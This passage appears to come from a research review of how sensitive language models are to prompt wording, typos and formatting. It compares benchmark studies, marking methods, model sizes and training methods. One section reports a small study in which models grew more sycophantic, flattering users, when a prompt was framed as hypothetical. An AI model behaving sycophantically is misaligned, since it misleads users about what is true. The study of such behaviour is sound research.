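| Finding names in financial documents | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
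| Translating Java to C# | 11.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Translating C# to Java | 8.7 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| Translating Java to Python | 6.8 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Working out a function from examples | 10.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

Both GPT-4 models had a smaller gap than GPT-3.5 on five of the seven tests. He et al. conclude that larger models are more robust, but acknowledge that they are assuming GPT-4 is larger, since OpenAI has not published its size.

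GPT-4 has a 54-point gap on HumanEval because, with the JSON prompt, it usually wrote out its reasoning in plain text and then stopped without producing any code. None of the other models did this, so a more capable model can have a weakness that a less capable one lacks.

The best format also changed between model generations. On MMLU, JSON was the best of the four formats for GPT-3.5 and the worst for both GPT-4 models.

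He and colleagues also measured how often a model gave identical responses in two formats. On MMLU, GPT-3.5's responses matched less than half the time for every pair of formats, and only 16% of the time between Markdown and JSON, while GPT-4's always matched more than half the time. The 16% probably reflects differences in the wording of the responses as well as in the chosen options, because GPT-3.5 was right 50% of the time with Markdown and 60% with JSON. Even if getting a question right in one format were independent of getting it right in the other, the model would have chosen the same correct option about 30% of the time.

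### What Brittlebench tested

Romanou and colleagues published *Brittlebench* in March 2026 and revised it in October. They altered benchmark questions in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Words | Typing errors, missing small words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text |
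| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase, or a paraphrase that adds explanation |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, or free rewording |

Some of the changes are severe. By default, the program gives each word a 50% chance of typing errors and merges or splits about 30% of words. It leaves mathematical expressions alone so that a typing error can't change the answer to a calculation.

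Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two, HumanEval and the school maths test GSM8K, require longer written answers and were used to test only two open models.

The commercial models were the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The researchers asked both to reply with only the letter of an option and set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning.

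The table shows the change in each group that lowered average accuracy most across the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column averages the four groups. Losses are in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model and release | Words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
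| GPT-5, August 2025 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, April 2025 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, April 2025 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, April 2025 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, July 2024 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, December 2024 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |

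### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least accuracy on average. Paraphrases hardly affected it, and padding the question with spaces or line breaks raised its accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. Its largest losses came from runs of extra spaces (6.49 points), missing small words (4.56) and typing errors (4.28).

GPT-5 lost more accuracy on average than Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-5 was slightly less accurate than Qwen3-4B on the unaltered questions (73.97% against 75.71%), so the difference can't be explained by more accurate models having more correct answers to lose, which *The Wording Effect* reports for open models. Padding lowered GPT-5's accuracy by less than a point, while each of the other twelve changes lowered it by at least 3.5. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.68 points and no other model's by more than 1.1.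 Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's by 4.6 to 5.7 points and no other model's by more than 1.2.

The losses are similar even though the changes are very different, so they may have a common cause, perhaps in how the tests ran on GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues don't examine this possibility. The losses also seem concentrated in some of the benchmarks. When the researchers repeatedly drew six benchmarks at random, allowing repeats, the loss from the worst paraphrase ranged from 0.69 to 12.35 points in 95% of draws. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning, but they note that many evaluations use the minimal reasoning setting to save computation.

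Many answers can change even when average accuracy falls only slightly. The brittleness score, the share of variance in correctness due to prompt changes, was more than 25% in the commercial models and roughly half in most of the open ones. If the six benchmarks are treated as one test, a brittleness score of 0.25 at Claude's average accuracy of 77% corresponds to a PSS of about 0.09, so switching prompts would change whether an answer is right about 9% of the time. Claude's average loss over the 15 changes was 1.5 points, so most of these changed answers cancel out in the accuracy score.

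### Do the open models challenge the scaling hypothesis?

Romanou and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that scale makes models robust. The open models they tested only partly support that challenge. The average worst loss fell from 11.45 points in the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 5.72 in the larger one. In Qwen3, it rose from 4.60 to 6.63 and then fell to 3.57 as size increased, so the largest model in each family was the steadiest. In the March version of the paper, they write more cautiously that scale "mitigates, but does not eliminate" sensitivity.

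Two of the 15 changes produce most of the pattern, however. The next table recalculates the averages from the losses listed for each change.

| | Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | Qwen3, 4B → 8B → 32B |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 11.5 → 5.7 points | 4.6 → 6.6 → 3.6 points |
| Without quotation marks | 6.9 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 2.9 → 3.6 |
| Without quotation marks and personas | 3.9 → 4.3 | 3.8 → 2.9 → 3.6 |
| All changes, with worked examples | 11.5 → 10.3 | 4.4 → 10.4 → 7.7 |
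| Average loss instead of worst loss | 4.7 → 3.1 | 2.3 → 2.4 → 2.0 |

Quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.61 points, and a persona lowered it by 14.78. The same two changes lowered the 70B model's score by 10.51 and 5.31 points. With those changes excluded, the larger Llama was slightly more sensitive than the smaller one. The peak in sensitivity at Qwen3-8B comes entirely from quotation marks, which lowered that model's score by 16.47 points, compared with 7.17 for the 4B model and 4.64 for the 32B model.

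Adding worked examples to the prompts almost removed the larger Llama's advantage and made the two larger Qwen3 models more sensitive than the smallest. In POSIX and ProSA, by contrast, worked examples usually reduced sensitivity.

The quotation marks may have affected the form of the answers more than the models' knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.87% with quotation marks and 10.67% with both quotation marks and worked examples. Guessing would give roughly 25%, since most of the benchmarks have four options. A model that scores far below that is probably giving many answers that the marking program can't read. According to the paper's appendix, the model can reason freely but must put its final answer between two tags, and a program then extracts the letter. A larger model may lose fewer points because it follows the instruction about tags more reliably.

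The March version, which scored the open models by option ranking, supports this explanation. Model size made little difference in that version. The average loss over all the changes was 2.77 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.33 for the 70B model. For Qwen3, it was 1.90, 1.08 and 2.14 points as size increased. The scoring method also greatly affected accuracy. Qwen3-32B scored 54.76% on the unaltered questions in the March version and 81.53% in the revision.

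How much the loss shrinks with model size also depends on the benchmarks. In the researchers' results without paraphrases, the average loss on all six benchmarks fell from 15.3 points to 7.6 between the two sizes of Llama 3.1. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA alone, it fell only from 8.47 to 7.14.

The effect of model size is most regular for errors within words, where the worst loss fell by a quarter from the smallest to the largest Llama 3.1 model and by a fifth in Qwen3. These differences are small compared with the variation between benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-70B still lost 7 points. So *Brittlebench* is good evidence that large models remain sensitive, but it doesn't show that scale has no effect.

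### When the answer is code or a calculation

The losses were much larger on the two benchmarks with longer answers. Errors within words lowered the HumanEval score of Qwen3-32B from 37.20% to 0.92% and that of Llama-3.3-70B from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models often copied the errors into their programs. For example, one wrote `numbe r` instead of `number`, so the program didn't run even though its logic was right.

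These results overstate the problem for ordinary requests, because a HumanEval prompt includes the first lines of a program, where splitting a variable name breaks the code. An ordinary sentence is still clear when one of its words is split.

The same prompt changes affected two large open models very differently. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.05% to 20.47%, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 53.75% to 49.23%. Added context raised Llama's accuracy by almost 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 11.

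Real prompts can also contain several irregularities at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with two changes made at once, and some pairs of changes lowered accuracy by about 45%. They didn't repeat this test on the commercial models.

### Does reasoning help?

Many recent commercial models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Romanou and colleagues tested whether this protects Claude Opus 4.5 against typing errors, extra spaces and missing small words. These changes lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without reasoning, and from 93.02% to 90.64% with reasoning.

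The loss shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38, a statistically significant but small improvement. In relative terms, the loss hardly changed, because the altered prompts raised the number of errors by about a third in both cases. Reasoning helped Claude answer more questions correctly, but it did little to reduce the effect of the altered prompts.

The researchers also had GPT-5 rate the quality of Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100. The altered prompts lowered the average rating by about 2 points, and better reasoning tended to go with correct answers. The researchers suggest that reasoning protects a model mainly when the altered prompt doesn't also damage the reasoning.

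In a newer model, reasoning made the accuracy losses larger. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. In 10% of the words, they either replaced one letter with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard or swapped it with the next letter. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and school maths.

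| Model | Unaltered | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 2024 to 2026 | 73.9% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

When prompts contained wrong-key typos, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it, about as much as Llama-3.1-8B (14.6). GPT-4o, an older and less accurate model, lost only 8.0. Swapped letters hurt the commercial models less than the open ones. Filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models.

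Zhu and colleagues trace the losses to the way models divide text into tokens. A misspelt word breaks into unusual fragments, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. The team also found that damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K. If a typo changed a digit, a model that reasoned correctly from the new number would be marked wrong. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from correct answers to altered questions, which could affect models that reason carefully more than those that don't.

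In their results, swapped letters lowered the GSM8K score of a model with 70 billion parameters by 13 points, and the scores of the four smaller open models by 20 to 28 points.

### Tests of misalignment

Misalignment tests measure behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery, so accuracy can't explain their results. In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small team ran such tests on 14 models of widely varying capability and described the results in a forum post. They found no clear relation between a model's capability and how much changes to the prompt affected it, though they had expected more capable models to be less affected.

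Researchers made 26 variations of each prompt, from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing, and measured honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The only consistent effect came from presenting a situation as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic but arguably also changes the meaning of the prompt. The behavior of more capable models changed less, but this pattern depended mainly on a few weak Llama models.

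The project was too small to rule out a relation. It used only two or three original prompts per test and four responses per variation, and many models scored so close to the minimum or maximum that their scores had little room to change. The team also ran each original prompt 20 times to see how much scores varied by chance. On the sycophancy test, almost all the models' scores varied more between prompts than between repeats of the same prompt. The difference was less clear on the other two tests.

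### Models from late 2026

Most results on models from the second half of 2026 come from brief checks within studies of other subjects. They suggest that the effect of rewording depends heavily on the task.

*AlienBench* (2026), a test of originality, gives one of the largest effects. It requires a model to imagine a creature from another planet and scores how novel the creature's structure is. These are the lowest and highest average scores across the original prompt and five rewordings:

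| Model, all from 2026 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.80 | 6.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.13 | 5.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.80 | 3.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 5.40 |

The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra coming first of the four with one rewording and last with another. But each average for a reworded prompt comes from only ten responses, and some rewordings change what the prompt suggests. For example, three of the four models scored highest when the prompt said "organism", which also covers plants and microbes.

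Differences this large can partly be due to chance, because a model's results also vary when the prompt stays the same. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports three runs of the same 25 engineering problems. GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper companion to GPT-6 Astra, solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. Researchers who ran GPT-6 Sol only once with each of two prompts could easily mistake this variation for prompt sensitivity.

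A model's results on individual tasks can vary even when its overall score is steady. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) had the most stable overall score from run to run, but its results on individual tasks varied more than those of any other model. The typical variation within a task was 16.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra.

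*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in how often any of four models put a protected subject first in a decision when the questions were reworded. It used 262 questions and one paraphrase of each, and two other models had checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning. However, comparing overall rates can miss individual decisions that change in opposite directions.

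Changing the subject matter around a problem can have a larger effect than rewording it. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compared formal versions of a problem with versions set in biology, using three GPT and three Claude models available by September 2026. The biology setting affected the Claude models more than the GPT models. However, that setting also brings in background knowledge that may point to a different answer, so the comparison changes more than the wording.

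Rewording a question can also change which websites a model cites when it searches the web. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) compared the websites that models cited for 30 questions and their paraphrases. The set of sites changed more often with newer models, for 13% of questions with GPT-4o (May 2024), 47% with GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and 83% with GPT-5.4 (2026). However, a search can return different sites even when the question is identical, and different sites can support the same answer.

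## Why do the studies reach different conclusions?

The studies disagree about the effect of model size mainly because they measure sensitivity and score answers in different ways. Differences between model families explain much of the remaining disagreement. The table lists ten studies that each compared at least two sizes of one family.

| Study | Sizes compared | Prompt change | Measure | Tuning | Worked examples | Larger models were |
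|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidinger and colleagues | OPT, 1.3B and 30B | Wording | Gap in accuracy | Both | None | Mixed |
| Sclar and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Layout | Spread | Base | 1 or 5 | Still sensitive, trend not measured |
| Voronov and colleagues | Falcon, 1B to 40B; Llama 2, 13B and 70B | Layout, some wording | Standard deviation of accuracy | Base | 2 or 4 | Steadier or no different |
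| Chatterjee and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B and 13B; OLMo, 1B and 7B | Layout, wording, spelling | POSIX | Both | None | Mostly steadier in Llama 2, less steady in OLMo |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B and 70B; Qwen1.5, 7B to 72B | Wording, added instructions | PSS | Tuned | Varied | Steadier in Llama 3, no different in Qwen1.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B to 70B; Gemma, 2B and 7B | Wording | Variation in judged quality | Tuned | None | No steadier |
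| Su and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Separator between examples | Spread | Tuned | Several | Mixed |
| Qin and colleagues | Six series, 0.5B to 72B | Layout, some wording | IPS | Both | Mostly none | Steadier |
| Romanou and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B; Qwen3, 4B to 32B | Typos, spacing, context, wording | Loss of accuracy | Tuned | With and without | Steadiest at the largest size, but only without examples in Qwen3 |
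| Sadrieh | Llama 3, 1B and 8B; Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | Wording, structure | Variance per question | Tuned by the author | None | Steadier |

### Kind of change and range of sizes

The best tests of whether the kind of prompt change matters are in Chatterjee and colleagues' paper and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which both applied several kinds to the same models. In the Llama 2 base models, POSIX values on MMLU fell with size for paraphrases but not for templates. Whether researchers reported an improvement with size would therefore depend on which of the two they tested.

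But Qin and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to both kinds of prompt change, while OLMo's sensitivity increased with size for every kind. The kind of change therefore explains some of the mixed results within Llama 2, but not why model families differ.

The range of model sizes explains more of the disagreement. In POSIX, Llama 2's sensitivity to templates on MMLU hardly changed between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Voronov and colleagues compared Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 18% to 57% lower in the larger model, depending on the test. They also used a different measure and a different number of worked examples from POSIX, so the range of sizes may not be the only reason the results differ.

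Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by using one measure for seven sizes of Qwen2.5. IPS fell by only 0.5% from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters but by 11% from 32 to 72 billion, even though the first step triples the parameter count and the second only slightly more than doubles it. A study of only the two smallest models would probably have reported no effect of size.

### Tuning and worked examples

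Tuning explains little of the disagreement. Chatterjee and colleagues tested Llama 2 in its base and chat versions, as did Qin and colleagues. In the first study, the larger model had the lower POSIX value in seven of nine comparisons between base models and eight of nine between chat models. In the second, IPS fell by 12% in the base models and 15% in the chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Tuning can change a model's sensitivity a great deal, but it hardly altered the effect of size in these tests.

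Adding worked examples to the prompt can change how model size affects sensitivity, but not in a consistent direction. In ProSA, larger Qwen1.5 models gained more from extra examples than smaller ones did. In Brittlebench, adding examples nearly removed the larger Llama 3.1 model's advantage. The ProSA team says it lacked the computing resources to study how sensitivity changes as the number of examples grows.

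The studies may disagree partly because a model needs some grasp of a task before examples help much. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) gave untuned models four examples per prompt and scored their answers from 0 to 1. Llama-3.2-1B's average rose from 0.051 to 0.192, far below the 0.479 it reached after ordinary instruction tuning. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 0.434 to 0.660, slightly above the 0.634 it reached after tuning.

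### The same models under two measures

The studies by Cao et al. and Chatterjee et al. come closest to isolating the effect of the measure. Both tested Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat on paraphrases of open-ended requests, without worked examples. POSIX was 10% lower for the larger model, while the standard deviation of judged quality was 23% higher. The two studies' requests and paraphrases were not identical, but the choice of measure is the most likely reason for the opposite results.

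The number of prompts also affects how reliably a study can measure judged quality. Zhuo and colleagues used only three prompt variants on their two open-ended benchmarks because OpenAI's service was expensive, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of model size.

Sadrieh's comparison is even closer, because he scored the same models on the same questions and prompts in two ways. His main score, Rouge-L, measures how much a written answer overlaps with the correct one, and his second method is option ranking. The table averages his results over ten training methods. As before, the variance covers only questions that the model answered well with at least one prompt.

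| Measure and scoring | Llama 3, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per question, written answers | 0.111 → 0.032 | 0.115 → 0.033 |
| Variance per question, option ranking | 0.163 → 0.148 | 0.064 → 0.058 |
| Best prompt minus worst, written answers | 28.7 → 21.7 points | 22.5 → 29.6 points |
| Best prompt minus worst, option ranking | 17.1 → 20.4 points | 9.9 → 7.0 points |

In Sadrieh's tests, the effect of model size depended on the answer method. When the models wrote their answers, the larger models' variance was 71% lower in both families, Llama 3 and Qwen3. When Sadrieh ranked the options instead, it was only about 10% lower. The method also changed whether the gap between the best and worst prompts narrowed or widened with size. In Llama 3, the gap narrowed with written answers and widened with option ranking, while in Qwen3 it did the reverse.

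Seleznyov and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to prompt changes when ranking options, but not when writing answers. They required written answers to match exactly, so an answer in an unexpected form scored nothing. Sadrieh gave partial credit and had trained all his models to answer in the expected form, which probably reduced the effect of such errors. Neither scoring method consistently favours larger models, so no simple correction would make the studies agree.

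Sadrieh argues that option ranking can hide sensitivity, because the right option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others, while the text the model would write may change completely. His results for Llama 3 don't fit this well, because the 8B model's variance was more than four times as high with option ranking as with written answers. However, partial credit may have lowered the figure for written answers.

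### How much comes from rigid marking?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from marking methods that failed to recognise correct answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Besides the usual marking methods, they used a language model as judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response.

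The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge. With option ranking, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge marked its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and twelve templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

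The ranking of the four open models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

A judge isn't always necessary, as long as the marking method accepts every valid form of the right answer. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a program that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent gave results about as steady as the judge's.

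Results for Gemma-2-9B show how much the match between prompt and marking method matters. Seleznyov and colleagues found the model very steady with option ranking and very unsteady with written answers, while Hua and colleagues found the opposite. The templates in Hua and colleagues' *Flaw or Artifact?* asked for answers in different forms, such as letters or numbers, so the options the program ranked may not always have matched the form the model would have used.

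Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers for each benchmark, covering 50 questions with all twelve templates. Gemma-2-9B wrote the answers for three benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini for the other three. On 27% of all the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. This is a larger effect than the researchers suggest when they conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

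The researchers measured how far correctness agreed across templates with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level. It converts directly into the brittleness score:

$$\Pi = (1 - \kappa)\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Here $\kappa$ is Fleiss' kappa and $k$ is the number of templates. The brittleness scores range from 0.19 to 0.30 on the six benchmarks, so prompt changes still caused about a fifth to almost a third of the variance in correctness. Rigid marking explains most of the variation in Gemma's overall accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but many individual answers still changed with the prompt when people did the marking.

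### Does rigid marking affect small models more?

Sclar and colleagues provide some evidence that invalid answers matter somewhat less in larger models. With prefix matching and one worked example, differences in the share of valid answers accounted for 49% of the variation in accuracy in Llama-2-7B and 41% in Llama-2-13B. With five examples, the figures were 58% and 44%. However, these figures include differences between tasks as well as between formats. *Flaw or Artifact?* can't address this question because it doesn't compare two sizes of one model family.

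Larger models don't always answer in the required format, however. In experiments by Sadrieh and Štefánik, before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored below 0.1, as did the two much smaller models, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.434. The researchers report that the untuned Llama models largely failed to follow the prompt format. The two 8B models are about the same size, so the gap between them is probably due to training.

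### When higher scores look like steadiness

A model's average score and its steadiness can also be linked when its size stays the same. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. They gave all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, to one model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus, and had Grok 4 Fast score the answers from 1 to 100.

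Instructions with higher average scores varied less across their eleven versions. The researchers fitted a straight line:

$$\text{average score} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

The line has an R² of 0.70, so differences in standard deviation account for 70% of the variation in average scores. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law, but it describes differences between instructions, not between model sizes.

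Simple arithmetic can produce much of this relationship between average score and variation. Suppose a model scores 92 on ten versions of an instruction and 12 on the eleventh. Its average is 84.7 and its standard deviation is 23. If one of the ten scores of 92 also drops to 12, the average falls to 77.5 and the standard deviation rises to 31. As long as failures are rare, each additional one lowers the average and increases the variation.

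By the same arithmetic, a larger model that fails less often has a higher average and a lower standard deviation, even if it is no better at recognising that two prompts mean the same thing. Choi's results for reworded questions fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B does not, because the two models are almost equally accurate.

The scoring method probably increased the variation that Xie and colleagues measured. The judge saw all eleven answers together and was told to use the whole scale and give different scores even for subtle differences. Some prompt variants also made the request vaguer, which can change what counts as a good answer.

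Xie and colleagues then built a program that rewrites prompts with more technical terms and more explicit directions. In tests on six types of task, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell by 23% to 53%. The average score rose on four types but fell from 78.9 to 72.6 in creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 in medical questions. Rewriting a prompt can therefore make the quality of answers more consistent but lower on average.

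### What else differs between two sizes?

Models in one family differ in more than parameter count. Even if a developer trains every size on the same text, a 70B model gets a tenth as much text per parameter as a 7B one. Developers may also tune the sizes differently or release them at different times. For instance, the two Llama models in Sadrieh's study come from the Llama 3.2 and 3.1 releases.

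Some researchers also introduce differences other than size between the models they compare. Sclar and colleagues compressed only their largest Llama 2 model, and Sadrieh trained his small and large models in different ways.

Sadrieh trained Llama-3.2-1B three times, each time with a different single prompt per dataset. The variance per question ranged from 0.103 to 0.149, a 44% difference caused only by the choice of training prompts. A similar difference between a small model and a large one may have nothing to do with their size.

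This is also why two or three sizes can't establish a trend. If sensitivity were unrelated to model size, the larger of two models would still be less sensitive half the time. Sensitivity would fall at every step one time in six with three sizes, and one time in 5,040 with seven. The fall in IPS at all six steps in Qwen2.5 is therefore much stronger evidence of a trend within that family.

More questions and prompts make the result for each model more precise, but they don't increase the number of models. The 18 POSIX comparisons for Llama 2 involve only two pairs of models, so something unusual in one model's training could affect nine comparisons at once. Most of the studies in the table cover only one or two model families, which gives little evidence about whether an effect extends to others.

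### Training for steadiness at a fixed size

Sadrieh's thesis on prompt-agnostic models shows that training can reduce sensitivity without adding parameters. Ordinary training averages the conflicting changes produced by different phrasings, while Sadrieh's method calculates the changes separately for each phrasing.

One of his methods, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of the changes for each phrasing. For each parameter, it then adds up the increases and decreases separately across phrasings, and averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. The other method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random but otherwise works the same way.

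The table shows the variance per question for written answers. In both rows, each training batch contained every phrasing of its questions.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.111 | 0.034 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

Prompt-TIES removed 62% of the difference between the small and large Llama models and 71% in Qwen3, while the small models' average scores fell by less than a point. It helped the 8B models much less. Sadrieh attributes this to training only added parameters in those models, so larger models might still benefit from full training.

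The improvement depends on the measure, just as the effect of size does. With option ranking, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by only 11% in the small Llama model and 2% in the small Qwen3 model. Greater consistency also doesn't always mean more correct answers. Sadrieh examined six questions that the small Llama model had answered especially inconsistently. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every phrasing of four of them, but one of those answers was wrong.

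Training on more phrasings also helped, mainly on familiar tasks. Sadrieh compared training on one phrasing per dataset with training on all available phrasings, about six on average. On new questions from the training tasks, the extra phrasings lowered the variance by 56% in Llama-3.2-1B and 53% in Qwen3-0.6B. On unfamiliar tasks, they lowered it by only 23% and 11%. A model may therefore be much less sensitive to phrasing on benchmarks that resemble its training data than on others.

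Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the simplest existing training methods usually worked as well as more complex ones. Using only one phrasing in each batch raised Llama-3.2-1B's score with the worst prompt from 0.210 to 0.363. But with every method they tested, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of the model's performance.
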